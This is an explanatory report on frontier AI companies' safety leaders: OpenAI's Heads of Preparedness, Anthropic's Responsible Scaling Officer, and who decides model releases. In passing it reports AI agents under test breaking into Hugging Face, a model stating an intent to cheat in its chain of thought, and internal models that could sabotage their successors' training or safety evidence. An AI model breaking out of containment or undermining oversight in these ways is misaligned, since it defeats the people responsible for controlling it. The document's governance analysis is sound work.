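# Safety leaders at frontier AI companies: how they are hired, what authority they hold, and what the chief executive decides

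## What does a safety leader at an AI company do?

A safety leader at a frontier AI company is a senior person whose main duty is to find, judge or reduce the harm that the company's models could do. Frontier AI companies train models at or near the highest level of capability available at the time. The best known include OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude), Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI (Grok) and Microsoft.

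AI companies need safety leaders because a useful ability is often dangerous too. A model that helps a biologist rescue a failed experiment can help someone else grow a pathogen, and a model that finds security flaws for a network's owner can find them for an intruder. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which sets the company's rules for the most dangerous capabilities, defines "severe harm" as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026), which addresses Californian and European legal requirements, uses a much lower threshold and covers the risk that a model contributes to more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in losses, in a single incident. Harm can also occur without a malicious user. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models.

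Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives a reason why the job needs a senior person: safety goals require work, and sometimes sacrifices, from several parts of the company, and they can be "at cross-purposes with immediate competitive and commercial priorities". A junior tester can report that a model is dangerous but doesn't have the authority to make a product team accept a month's delay because of it.

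### The kinds of safety work

Companies divide safety work differently. In an update on its voluntary commitments, OpenAI (2025) listed a preparedness team, safety and alignment research teams, and platform safety teams. Anthropic groups its published safety goals under security, alignment, safeguards and policy. Together, the two lists cover five kinds of work.

Alignment research is the attempt to make models behave as their developers and users intend. Jan Leike was head of alignment at OpenAI until May 2024. A head of alignment delivers training methods and evidence about how a model behaves without exact instructions. Some of that evidence concerns whether anyone could catch the model misbehaving. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) gives the example of a model that writes its intention to cheat in its chain of thought, the text it produces while working toward an answer. Such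 a model is easier to monitor than one that leaves the intention out.

Testing for dangerous capabilities means finding out what harm a model could do if someone misused it or if it acted harmfully on its own. At OpenAI, the Head of Preparedness is responsible for this work. According to the company's job advertisement, *Head of Preparedness*, the holder delivers capability tests, threat models (accounts of how a particular harm could come about) and measures to reduce the risk. This is a separate problem from alignment, because even a perfectly obedient model is dangerous if it obeys a terrorist, and a model with few abilities is unlikely to do serious harm even if it disobeys.

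Product safeguards stand between the model and its users. The corresponding OpenAI title is Head of Safety Systems, whose department builds tests, safeguards and safety rules for models in real use. Anthropic (2026) keeps online a plain description, from October 2024, of the safeguards it was then planning. They had four layers: limits on who gets access, classifiers that screen requests and answers as they happen, slower and deeper checks afterwards, and a rapid response to "jailbreaks", the tricks by which users get round a model's refusals. The boundary with capability testing is blurry. The Head of Preparedness also oversees the design of safeguards, and OpenAI has advertised for a data scientist in the preparedness team to build and improve them. (That is a staff post, with no team to run.)

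The Chief Information Security Officer, a post found at OpenAI and most large companies, is in charge of security. An AI company's distinctive asset is its model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that make up the model. A thief who copies them can run the model without its maker's safeguards. The security officer puts controls in place, such as encryption and a rule that several people must approve access. Anthropic also planned to plant fake weights as bait for intruders. Since the Hugging Face break-in, the security department has also had to contain the model itself.

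Policy staff write and interpret the rules. The clearest example is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), who is responsible for carrying out the company's Responsible Scaling Policy. This includes proposing changes to the policy, checking major contracts against it and deciding what it means in doubtful cases. Other policy staff write the usage rules for customers or deal with governments. Companies handle much of what outsiders would call AI ethics separately from catastrophic risks. Anthropic addresses societal impacts outside its scaling policy, and in 2025 OpenAI moved political persuasion out of its Preparedness Framework. A leader with authority over biological risk may therefore have no authority over, for example, a chatbot's effect on an election.

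### The basic terms, in one example

A safety framework is a company's published rules on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it must do when it finds them. The terms below follow the April 2025 version of one such framework, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that the company was working on a replacement.

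Suppose OpenAI has trained a model that is unusually good at biology. The framework sets a capability threshold for this, which is a level of dangerous ability that triggers extra duties. A model reaches the "High" threshold if it can give a novice, meaning anyone with a basic technical background in the field, meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. That help is measured against what the same novice could have done with the tools of 2021.

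Testers ask the model about each step of making a biological weapon, from the first idea to release, and compile a Capabilities Report. The report goes to the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), which OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes as a team of internal safety leaders. The SAG decides whether the model has crossed the threshold. Test scores inform the decision but don't determine it, and the group can ask for evidence that takes longer to gather, such as laboratory studies. OpenAI treats the results of any single round of tests as a lower bound on the model's abilities, since users may later find better ways to elicit them.

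If the SAG finds that the model has crossed the threshold, the company needs safeguards, which are measures that make the ability less likely to lead to harm. It could train the model to refuse dangerous requests, monitor for users who get past the refusals, and limit the full biology features to laboratories it has vetted. Staff test how well each measure works and write a Safeguards Report.

Some risk will remain after these safeguards are in place. A patient attacker may find a phrasing that gets past them, or a vetted laboratory may employ the wrong person. Someone must decide whether to accept this residual risk. The last step is to decide whether to release the model, inside the company or to the public, or hold it back. Under the 2025 framework, the SAG makes a recommendation, and the chief executive, or a person the chief executive names, decides.

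The main weakness in this procedure is that OpenAI requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, but neither of its two frameworks gives a figure for how much remaining risk is acceptable. Two competent people could read the same Safeguards Report and disagree about whether to release the model, which is a large part of why it matters who reads the report and who decides.

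The threshold above "High" is "Critical", for abilities that open an unprecedented route to severe harm. At that level, the duties begin during development, whether or not the company plans to release the model. In *Path to Astra*, published on September 1, 2026, OpenAI announced that Astra was its first model to reach "Critical" in cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step.

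Companies share some safety vocabulary. OpenAI acknowledges that its paired reports parallel Anthropic's and that Meta's framework informed its criteria for choosing which capabilities to track. But the same term can mean different duties at different companies. For its thresholds, Anthropic now lists in separate columns what it plans to do itself and what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it does not promise to carry out the industry-wide measures on its own.

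### From training to public release

In November 2026, OpenAI described three stages in a model's life: research, internal deployment and external deployment. A model must pass a safety review to move from one stage to the next.

During research, while the company trains and tests a model, nobody yet knows how far to trust it, so OpenAI relies on containment. It believes frontier training should run without live internet access, inside sandboxes (closed computing environments) on a cluster cut off from the outside, and it has teams of its strongest models try to break out. Security and alignment leaders do most of the work at this stage. Capability testers can also take part, since OpenAI's 2025 framework provides for tests on an unfinished version if forecasts suggest that a model could be dangerous before release.

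Safety documentation is also moving earlier in development. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for succeeding at tasks. Ideally the document would be a "safety case", an evidence-based argument about risk of the sort used in aviation and nuclear power, though OpenAI calls that standard aspirational. Even so, the documentation gives a safety leader something to approve or refuse long before there is a product.

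Internal deployment begins when employees use the model for practical work. It is easy to overlook because the public doesn't see it. Anthropic's concern is that an AI system widely used inside an AI company could have the chance to tamper with the training of its successors or with the evidence about its own safety. OpenAI now monitors every internal deployment in which the model can use tools. Its 2025 framework also requires safeguards against the model itself, as distinct from its users, before large-scale internal use of a model rated "High" in cybersecurity. Anthropic must publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research than those it has already analysed in public. Because the deadline runs from that determination, employees may have been using the model for some time when the analysis appears.

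Once a model is released to external users, the leaders responsible for safeguards and usage policy take over much of the daily work. Their teams watch for abuse, ban accounts and, according to OpenAI, pass what they learn back to the teams that test and train models. The preparedness staff's results are also supposed to shape the launch. Under its framework, OpenAI is supposed to reassess whether the protection is enough if it finds that a safeguard is failing after release.

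It is harder to establish how often a senior body reviews all this. OpenAI wrote in November that its determinations at the three stages "may be reviewed" with the SAG, so an outsider cannot tell which ones are. However, OpenAI committed in its 2025 framework to a SAG review of every deployment within the framework's scope. Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, assessing the dangers of its models taken together. It adds a separate analysis when it publicly releases a significantly more capable model.

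### What gives the post force

Safety leaders with the same title can have very different power. How much they have depends mostly on their access to information, their staff and computing power, their say in the release decision, and their access to the chief executive or the board.

A safety leader needs to see the evidence while there is still time to act on it. A Capabilities Report that arrives the night before a launch is of little use. OpenAI has promised to send test results to the SAG before deployment and to let other employees ask for a summary, subject to limits for highly sensitive material. Anthropic has promised to share its complete Risk Reports with at least 200 employees, which would make it harder for a manager to limit bad news to a small group.

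Safety leaders need staff and computing power to carry out their plans. Tests and monitors run on the same scarce chips that the company needs for research and customers. Constantin put the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%, more than any safety team could cover from its own budget. Under the 2025 framework, the chief executive or a delegate provides the resources. At Anthropic, the RSO's duties include overseeing whether the policy gets enough of them. OpenAI's Head of Preparedness has a broad job but leads what the company calls a "small, high-impact team", and has to win the cooperation of research, engineering and product groups for the rest of the work.

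A safety leader's say in release decisions can range from a right to give advice to a veto. Job descriptions tend to be vague about this, but their verbs offer some indication. OpenAI asked its Head of Preparedness to ensure that test results "directly inform launch decisions", which only requires making sure the results are considered. The description of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer uses a stronger verb, "approving", and the officer shares the final judgement on a Risk Report with the chief executive.

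A safety leader's access to the chief executive or board depends on the reporting line, and each manager in between can soften or withhold a warning. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that the Head of Preparedness sits within the Safety Systems organisation, and the job advertisement does not mention the chief executive or the board. The RSO has more direct access and, together with the chief executive, sends each approved Risk Report and the internal criticism of it to Anthropic's board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints part of the board and has no financial stake in the company. OpenAI's board has a Safety and Security Committee that can review decisions and demand reports, but under the 2025 framework it demands them from the same company leaders whose decisions it oversees.

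## How do AI companies choose their safety leaders?

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, personally advertised the company's best-known safety post and announced who would fill it. Anthropic's founders have kept the equivalent duty among themselves. Nearly all the public evidence on recruitment comes from these two companies, because appointments at Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Microsoft have received much less coverage.

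### OpenAI's Heads of Preparedness

OpenAI's Head of Preparedness assesses catastrophic risks from the company's models. The post has the best-documented history of any safety leadership job at a frontier AI company. Three people have held it since 2023, none for a full year, and OpenAI went long periods without a named head.

| Period | Head of Preparedness | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2023 to July 2024 | Aleksander Madry | At least 7 months |
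| July 2024 to late March 2025 | Joaquin Quiñonero Candela | About 8 months |
| Late March 2025 to February 3, 2026 | No named head | Just over 10 months |
| February 3, 2026 to about July 2026 | Dylan Scandinaro | 5 to 6 months |
| Since about the end of July 2026 | No named head | About 4 months by early December 2026 |

OpenAI formed its Preparedness team in 2023 under Madry (also spelled Mądry), a professor on leave from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. He had directed the university's Center for Deployable Machine Learning and helped lead its AI Policy Forum, according to the news site Infobae (2026). An OpenAI employee posting on the Effective Altruism Forum as leopold described the new group as the company's main team for testing, forecasting and assessing catastrophic risk. It would also write and maintain OpenAI's counterpart to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. That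 December, Madry submitted a statement on the subject for OpenAI to a Senate forum on AI (*Statement of Aleksander Mądry, Head of Preparedness, OpenAI*, 2023).

In July 2024, OpenAI moved Madry without a public announcement to a job on AI reasoning, the ability of models to work through a problem in steps. The move came just days before US senators wrote to Altman about safety concerns, according to a report by The Information cited in the newsletter Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* (April 2025). Because the letter came after the move, the timing is weak evidence of the motive. A former senior employee told Obsolete that Madry had at one point been the only person in a safety-focused role "who was empowered at all". His new job still had some connection to safety, according to *OpenAI is hiring a ‘head of preparedness’ with a $550,000 salary* (Rogelberg,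 2025).

Candela took over, and Tejal Patwardhan, an early member who had graduated from Harvard in 2020, ran the team's daily work. SiliconANGLE also lists Lilian Weng, a senior safety executive, as overseeing preparedness in this period. Weng left the company in November 2024. In April 2025, Candela wrote on LinkedIn that three weeks earlier he had become "an intern" on an OpenAI team applying AI to healthcare. He had been a manager since 2009 and wanted to build things again. By December 2025 he was leading the company's recruitment.

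OpenAI didn't replace him. A spokesperson told Obsolete that several teams now shared the preparedness work, and that the company had put all governance under the Safety Advisory Group (SAG). The spokesperson said that the group's chair, Sandhini Agarwal, who had been at OpenAI for five years, decided which safeguards a model needed. But OpenAI went just over ten months without a named person whose whole job was to run the assessment of catastrophic risk.

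OpenAI ran no prominent public search for the first nine of those months. On December 27, 2025, Altman posted on X that the company was looking for a new head. He mentioned cybersecurity, biological capabilities and systems that can improve themselves, and warned that the job would be stressful from the start. He also mentioned users' mental health, which is quite different from the catastrophic risks the team was set up to assess. Rogelberg notes that OpenAI was facing several wrongful death lawsuits over ChatGPT and had said that month that some of its upcoming models could present a "high" cybersecurity risk. The public search was therefore also useful to the company as reassurance.

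Altman named Scandinaro 38 days later, on February 3, 2026. Tang (2026), in *OpenAI fills safety job listed at $555,000 with hire from rival Anthropic*, reported that he came from an AI safety team at Anthropic. Mint's *'Things to move fast': Sam Altman hires ex- Anthropic engineer* (2026) reported that he had been on Anthropic's technical staff since May 2025, after more than two and a half years as a product manager at Google DeepMind, where he worked on synthetic data for its Gemini models. He had also worked at Palantir, Unity Technologies and Everyday Robots. Altman called him by far the best candidate he had met for the role and said he would "sleep better tonight".

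Around the same time, OpenAI disclosed that a new coding model had been rated "high" in cybersecurity evaluations, as The Decoder's *OpenAI hires Anthropic's Dylan Scandinaro to lead AI safety* noted. OpenAI's staff must have done most or all of that assessment before Scandinaro arrived. This is some evidence that the company could apply its framework without a Head of Preparedness, although outsiders can't judge how well it did so.

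Scandinaro held the post only briefly and by August 2026 had moved to work on the implications of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better successors, according to TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026). OpenAI disputes that it disbanded the team. It told TNW that its research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI self-improvement all report to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. Jain's predecessor, Johannes Heidecke, left in July as the company merged safety with research, according to *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026). As of early December 2026, OpenAI has not publicly named a new Head of Preparedness. The post has had no named holder for more than 14 months of the three years since December 2023.

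Madry resigned from OpenAI in May 2026, saying that he wanted to work on how AI could change the way companies understand things, make decisions and operate. On October 19 he announced his return. In his view, AI progress had entered a different regime, in which safety had to become a central priority. *“Prioridad central”: un exjefe de Seguridad de OpenAI vuelve a la compañía* (2026), in the Argentine newspaper La Nación, reported that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that he had asked Madry to come back and work with him on the pace and implications of AI progress. Neither man gave a formal title for the role, according to Infobae. The work they described concerns OpenAI's strategy rather than running capability tests under the Preparedness Framework, so Madry's return doesn't by itself fill his old post.

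### Who decides, and how much the public learns

Altman's role in Scandinaro's appointment was unusually visible. He advertised the job, praised Scandinaro and promised to work with him "very closely" on changes across the company. Tang, Mint and The Decoder all present the appointment as Altman's announcement, and none mentions a vote by the board or its Safety and Security Committee. The board may have been consulted privately, but if its approval had been formally required, OpenAI would probably have mentioned it, because that would have made the appointment look more independent. Madry returned at the request of the chief scientist, which Altman publicly endorsed as "our request".

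OpenAI's chief executive, Altman, chose Scandinaro publicly, but the post was inside the Safety Systems organisation, with at least one manager between them. Scandinaro's access to Altman therefore depended heavily on Altman's promise to work with him. Such a promise can be more useful than a formal reporting line while the relationship is good, but it gives the safety leader nothing to appeal to if the chief executive loses interest.

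OpenAI has also been much more open about arrivals than departures. Altman publicly announced Scandinaro's hiring, but outsiders learned of Madry's reassignment from the press, of Candela's from his LinkedIn page weeks later, and of Scandinaro's from a Financial Times report that OpenAI partly disputes. Someone relying on the company's announcements could have thought the post was filled when it was empty.

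OpenAI hasn't said why it moved Madry in 2024, how many people it considered in 2025, or whether anyone turned the job down. The terms on which it can remove a Head of Preparedness are also unknown, and they matter more than the selection process for judging the holder's independence. Obsolete noted that OpenAI didn't name the members of the SAG when it updated the Preparedness Framework in April 2025. A former employee told the newsletter that they could never really tell what the company had promised on safety, whether it had kept the promise, or who was working on it.

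### Qualifications and pay

OpenAI wanted someone with experience in large technical systems, security, risk analysis or safety governance, according to SiliconANGLE. The candidate also had to be able to turn research findings into operational controls. The duties included setting risk thresholds and deciding when a model needed more safeguards or limits on its deployment.

These requirements are broad, and the three people who have held the job had little in common. Madry was an academic, Candela a career manager of technical teams, and Scandinaro a product manager who had moved into AI safety work. No profession yet trains people for this job the way accountancy trains auditors, so it makes sense for a company to look widely. But the qualifications SiliconANGLE lists all concern competence and don't include a record of standing up to an employer. That is harder to ask for in an advertisement,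 but it may be just as important when a launch is due.

OpenAI offered $555,000 a year plus equity, though Tang describes the figure as the top of a range for base pay. The salary is very high by ordinary standards, but it is harder to compare with the pay of senior AI researchers because AI companies don't normally publish what individual researchers earn. Anthropic's executive pay is available as a substitute comparison because the company had to disclose it when it filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026.

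Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, received a salary of $654,167 in 2025, according to the filing reported in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* (2026). OpenAI was offering its Head of Preparedness up to 85% of that salary. But salary was less than 4% of Amodei's $17.96 million package, and most of the rest was in shares and options.

The pay of Krishna Rao, Anthropic's chief financial officer, shows how much the equity can matter. He received $720,250 in 2025, with no new share awards. But when he joined in 2024, he was given 14 million options to buy shares at $1.30 each. At the end of 2025, when the shares were valued at $17.66, those options were worth roughly $229 million on paper, although he couldn't yet exercise more than half of them. A safety leader would probably get far less than a finance chief, but the comparison suggests that the unpublished equity grant could easily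 be worth more than the widely reported salary.

The equity can also affect the safety leader's judgement. Someone who owns many shares in an AI company loses money if a delayed launch hurts its prospects. They would also lose money if a catastrophe destroyed the company, so their interests aren't entirely opposed to caution. But the cost of a delay is certain and immediate, whereas a catastrophe is uncertain and much of the damage would fall on people who own no shares.

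### Anthropic's founders as safety officers

Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, committed the company to appointing a Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts. Instead of recruiting someone for the role, Anthropic gave it to one of its founders, Sam McCandlish, who was also chief technology officer.

Jared Kaplan, another co-founder and the chief science officer, took over the duty from McCandlish in October 2024, around the time of Anthropic's *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024). McCandlish stayed on as chief technology officer. According to the website AI Productivity, which reported the handover, Anthropic had acknowledged procedural problems in its first year under the policy. Some evaluations had run three days late, and the procedures for documenting them were unclear. The company said these lapses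 had posed minimal risk.

Anthropic was also advertising for a head of responsible scaling, one of several risk-management jobs mentioned in Silicon Republic's *Anthropic updates policy to address AI risks* (2024). A founder who already has an executive job has authority with colleagues and can settle disputes, but probably doesn't have time to check that every evaluation happens on schedule, which a full-time head of responsible scaling could do.

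No handover has been widely reported since then. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, lists the chief science officer among those who can veto big advances in capability under the policy's February 2026 version. Kaplan still had that title when Anthropic filed to go public in October, according to Mint's *IPO*. He was therefore probably still the RSO.

A founder in this position is hard to push aside. OpenAI could reassign its Heads of Preparedness, whereas Kaplan helped to create Anthropic and shares control of it. Under the plan in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company owned by the seven co-founders would hold 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters once the shares are on sale. It would have no vote on the directors elected by the Long-Term Benefit Trust, who are to form a majority of the board. If Kaplan objected to a release,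 his colleagues would have to take him seriously.

But he has a large financial stake in Anthropic's success. Mint reports that he holds 242.4 million shares, worth about $4.3 billion at the end-of-2025 price of $17.66, and the public offering could value them at several times as much. He also leads the company's science, so as RSO he judges the dangers of models that his own side of the company helped build.

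Kaplan's conduct in February 2026 illustrates the difficulty. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause the development of more powerful models if its safeguards fell behind, in a new version of its policy. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* reported that Kaplan defended the change to Time magazine, arguing that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". He may well have been right. If only the careful companies pause, the careless ones determine how fast AI advances, and the careful ones lose the chance to do safety research on the best models. But Kaplan was responsible for carrying out the policy, and he owned billions of dollars' worth of a company that benefited commercially from loosening it. That made his argument harder to believe than the same argument from an officer with no shares.

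### Insiders with influence and outsiders with independence

The main argument for appointing an insider is that safety leaders need other departments to cooperate, and people cooperate more readily with a colleague they know and trust. An insider can also start at once. Candela took over in the same month that OpenAI moved Madry, while the company needed ten months to replace Candela with an outsider.

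Insiders also know where to find information within the company. In November 2026, OpenAI announced that staff from four outside organisations would work as "embedded assessors" of its safety practices. In September, Altman had talked about giving such people "employee-like access". Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the access they got was much narrower. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. One of the four, Apollo Research, has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee who isn't on an approved list.

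OpenAI answered that no standards yet exist for such assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement. Even so, a Head of Preparedness can learn things in casual conversation that these assessors may never hear. Von Arx wanted more interviews because employees point out what an assessor has missed.

The argument for an outsider starts from the possibility that the safety leader reaches a conclusion the company doesn't want. When leopold announced the Preparedness team, a commenter asked whether OpenAI's senior managers would stop their research if the team concluded that this was the best way to reduce the risk, and later complained of getting no answer. An insider who has to deliver such a conclusion depends on its recipients for salary, equity and the next job. Even without making threats, the company can draw the safety leader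 away by offering more appealing work. Candela seems to have been happy to move to the healthcare team, but his departure left the post empty, as a dismissal would have.

A safety leader hired from a rival brings experience of another company's safety work and has no old loyalties, but this independence doesn't last. Scandinaro had worked at two of OpenAI's main competitors in less than four years. From his first day at OpenAI, he was an employee with equity in the company, so he may have had little of an outsider's protection. He may also have been at a disadvantage as an outsider, because he had few established allies in the research and product groups whose cooperation he needed.

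Having a university post to return to makes it easier for a safety leader to refuse an order or to speak out after leaving, but it doesn't help them keep the job. Madry had a post at MIT to go back to when OpenAI took him off preparedness. He stayed at the company for almost two more years in other work, and in October 2026 he was still on leave from the university.

Three people at OpenAI and two at Anthropic are a small sample, but they suggest that a leader's background matters less than who can reassign them. OpenAI's three heads came to the job by different routes, and all lost or left it within a year. Kaplan has probably lasted longer than any of them because of his position in the company, which also makes his independence doubtful.

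An influential insider is therefore the better choice to run the tests and get safeguards built. Someone who owns no shares in the company and can't be reassigned by it should check that person's conclusions, and should have much better access than OpenAI's embedded assessors have had so far. A fixed term that only the board could cut short would also give an insider some protection. The closest thing OpenAI had in 2025 was the one-year term of the SAG's chair, which the company introduced to bring in fresh perspectives rather than to make the chair harder to remove.

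## Who can stop a release under the companies' own rules?

At OpenAI, the chief executive can stop a release, and the board can overrule him. The Safety Advisory Group (SAG), which reviews the risk reports, can only recommend against a release. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) shares the judgement with the chief executive and so comes closer to having a veto than the SAG does. Google DeepMind asks internal councils for approval. Meta and Microsoft left the decision to senior executives in their 2025 frameworks. xAI's 2025 framework sets test scores that a model must meet but doesn't make clear who decides whether to release it.

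Companies commonly promise not to release a dangerous model without adequate protection. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an early comparison of three companies' policies by the research nonprofit METR, found conditions for halting development and deployment in all three. But someone has to decide whether the protection is adequate, and even a firmly worded promise is weak if that person wants the release to go ahead or owes their job to someone who does.

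### OpenAI's decision rules

OpenAI sets out its decision rules on a single page, Appendix B of the Preparedness Framework (version 2, April 2025). In the appendix, "OpenAI Leadership" means the chief executive or a person he designates. Leadership appoints the members and chair of the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), makes every final decision, and accepts any risk that remains after safeguards are in place. The appendix doesn't mention the Head of Preparedness.

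OpenAI doesn't limit whom the chief executive may designate, so he could pick the head of safety or the executive whose product depends on the model's release. The company doesn't promise to say publicly who made a particular decision.

Leadership may also decide without the SAG, and not only in emergencies or when the decision makes a model safer. OpenAI explains that the group can't "filibuster", that is, block a decision by never finishing its review. There is a reasonable case for this rule, because a panel that could delay a launch indefinitely would have a veto in practice, and a company that discovers a dangerous flaw shouldn't have to convene a committee before switching the model off. For emergencies, though, OpenAI already has a fast track, in which the SAG handles a report urgently and its chair works with leadership on an immediate response.

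SAG members serve for one year, after which leadership may reappoint them. OpenAI doesn't say whether leadership can remove a member sooner. The chair makes any final decisions the group needs, and the company expects that role to rotate. OpenAI hasn't published a voting rule, so the SAG could still recommend releasing a model that most members thought was too dangerous if the chair disagreed with them. The majority's view would then reach the chief executive only if the chair passed it on or a member went to him directly.

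The SAG has some powers of its own. According to OpenAI, it approves the threat models behind the thresholds and makes the final decision when it is unclear whether the framework covers a model. It can also call for deeper tests and ask independent experts to examine the evidence. The SAG can slow a launch this way but can't stop it, though once it has found that a model is "High", a release without safeguards becomes very hard to defend. It's unclear how secure these powers are, because Appendix B gives leadership "all final decisions" and makes no exception for those assigned to the SAG elsewhere in the framework.

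Some launches may never reach the SAG. The framework covers every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release externally, major new agents (even if only employees use them), and significant changes to an existing model, such as publishing its weights. It doesn't cover a launch whose risks an earlier Safeguards Report already addresses. This exemption is sensible because OpenAI updates its models constantly and most updates change little, but a product team can use it to avoid a review by arguing that an earlier report still applies. The SAG decides unclear cases, but only if someone refers them to it.

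Under the framework, only the board can overrule leadership, by reversing a decision or ordering a different course. However, OpenAI promises no waiting period between leadership's decision and the launch, and leadership has no explicit duty to tell the board when it rejects the SAG's advice. The board could therefore learn of a disagreement only after the model is public. OpenAI can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but that doesn't undo earlier harm, and nobody can recall published weights.

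OpenAI may also relax its safeguards if another company releases a model with High or Critical abilities without comparable safeguards. It must first judge that doing so wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it must acknowledge the change publicly and remain more protective than the competitor. A SAG member who objects to a release may therefore have to argue about the rest of the industry as well as the model. The public acknowledgement is probably the most useful of these conditions, because outsiders can check whether it happened.

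### How the rules changed after 2023

OpenAI's chief executive also had the final say under the first version of the framework, *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), and the board could reverse him. But that version gave a safety leader a stronger basis for objecting, because it tied decisions to scores. SD Times' *OpenAI creates a framework for understanding and dealing with the risks* describes four levels, from low to critical, that OpenAI would assign to a model after taking its safeguards into account. The company could release only models that scored medium or lower, and could continue developing only those that scored high or lower. In *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, the blogger thezvi approved of having separate thresholds for deployment and further training.

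The 2025 version has no such limit on the score after safeguards. Someone who wants to stop a launch can no longer cite a score above the limit, as they could under the 2023 rules, and has to persuade others that the safeguards do not "sufficiently minimize" the risk.

OpenAI had a good reason for the change. Under the old method, staff reran the capability tests on the model with its safeguards on, an approach OpenAI called flawed in 2025. A model trained to refuse dangerous requests can score low because it refuses the tester, even though an attacker with the right jailbreak would get the full ability back. The newer method measures the ability with refusals almost entirely removed, then assesses each safeguard separately. This gives much better evidence about the danger, but OpenAI dropped a clear limit when it made the change. It could have kept a clear limit by setting a minimum standard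 for the safeguards, such as how many hours of expert effort a jailbreak must take.

The SAG's access to the board also seems to have weakened. According to SD Times, the group was originally meant to review reports and present them to both leadership and the board. Under the 2025 rules, all of its recommendations go to leadership. The board's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) has "visibility into processes" and can ask for more, but only if it knows there is something to ask about.

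### The 2026 framework and the unfinished rewrite

OpenAI's second safety document, the Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026, didn't change who decides on releases. OpenAI (2026) said in its announcement that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. The new document refers readers to Appendix B for details of how OpenAI governs deployment.

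The newer framework adds a requirement that OpenAI document why it considers a model's risks acceptable and what foreseeable conditions would invalidate that reasoning. The SAG's recommendations inform this justification. After an accident, investigators can use the document to compare what the company expected with what happened. But OpenAI is not required to record the case against accepting the risks.

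The framework also gives oversight of systemic risk for EU purposes to the board of OpenAI Ireland Limited, the subsidiary that provides the company's most capable models in the EU. OpenAI doesn't say whether that board could block a European release that the American parent wanted.

The SAG reviews proposed changes to OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and makes a recommendation, but leadership decides, as it does with releases. The chief executive can therefore change the rules that are supposed to restrain him, unless the board reverses the change. Those who may propose updates to OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework include the SAG, the Head of Preparedness, the Chief Information Security Officer and executive leadership. The legal department runs the process. The SSC and the Irish board receive material changes "for oversight", which is weaker than a right to approve them.

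Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reported in August 2026 that OpenAI was rewriting the Preparedness Framework because its models were approaching or reaching the framework's critical thresholds. OpenAI doesn't appear to have published a replacement by early December, so the rules in Appendix B are probably still in force. When OpenAI rated Astra as Critical on September 1, it linked to the April 2025 announcement, and its *Safety* news page listed no new version among its items from October 7 to November 9.

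The delay is awkward for OpenAI because the company wrote in April 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical. It also said it would halt further development of such a model until it had specified safeguards that met a Critical standard. OpenAI may well consider that condition met, since its September post included a section on the safeguards required for critical capabilities, and Axios had reported in August that a significant number of Astra workloads were on hold until they met a tougher security standard. But the post was about one model, and OpenAI had led readers to expect a revised general rule with a stated process behind it.

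OpenAI's practice has changed faster than its published framework. A model must now pass a safety review between stages, but OpenAI doesn't say in its November account who conducts these reviews or who can fail a model.

OpenAI has gone further for training. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, OpenAI recommended in September that developers monitor models during reinforcement learning with a system that alerts a person on call and automatically pauses the run before the model does harm. OpenAI said it was working on a framework to codify its training practices, but the September guidelines didn't cover deployment. If OpenAI follows its own advice, a monitoring program could halt a training run without anyone's permission, while the company's senior safety advisers still couldn't halt a release. The difference is partly justified, because a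 paused run is easy to restart and a mistaken pause sets the company back less than a cancelled launch. OpenAI would still need a rule about who may restart the run.

### An imagined release that the SAG opposes

Suppose OpenAI wants to release a new model in six weeks, and the model is unusually good at breaking into computer systems. Testers run automated evaluations on a version that almost never refuses, using the most capable settings and the best available supporting software, to approximate what a determined attacker could do with it. The model passes the score that OpenAI set in advance as a sign of High ability. The testers send the SAG a Capabilities Report containing the results and anything that affects how reliable they are.

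The SAG can decide that the model has crossed the threshold, decide that it hasn't, or ask for more evidence. In this case it asks for more evidence. Two weeks later, expert hackers report that the model can carry out an entire attack on a reasonably well-defended target by itself, which meets one of OpenAI's definitions of High ability in cybersecurity. The SAG finds that the model has crossed the threshold and recommends safeguards.

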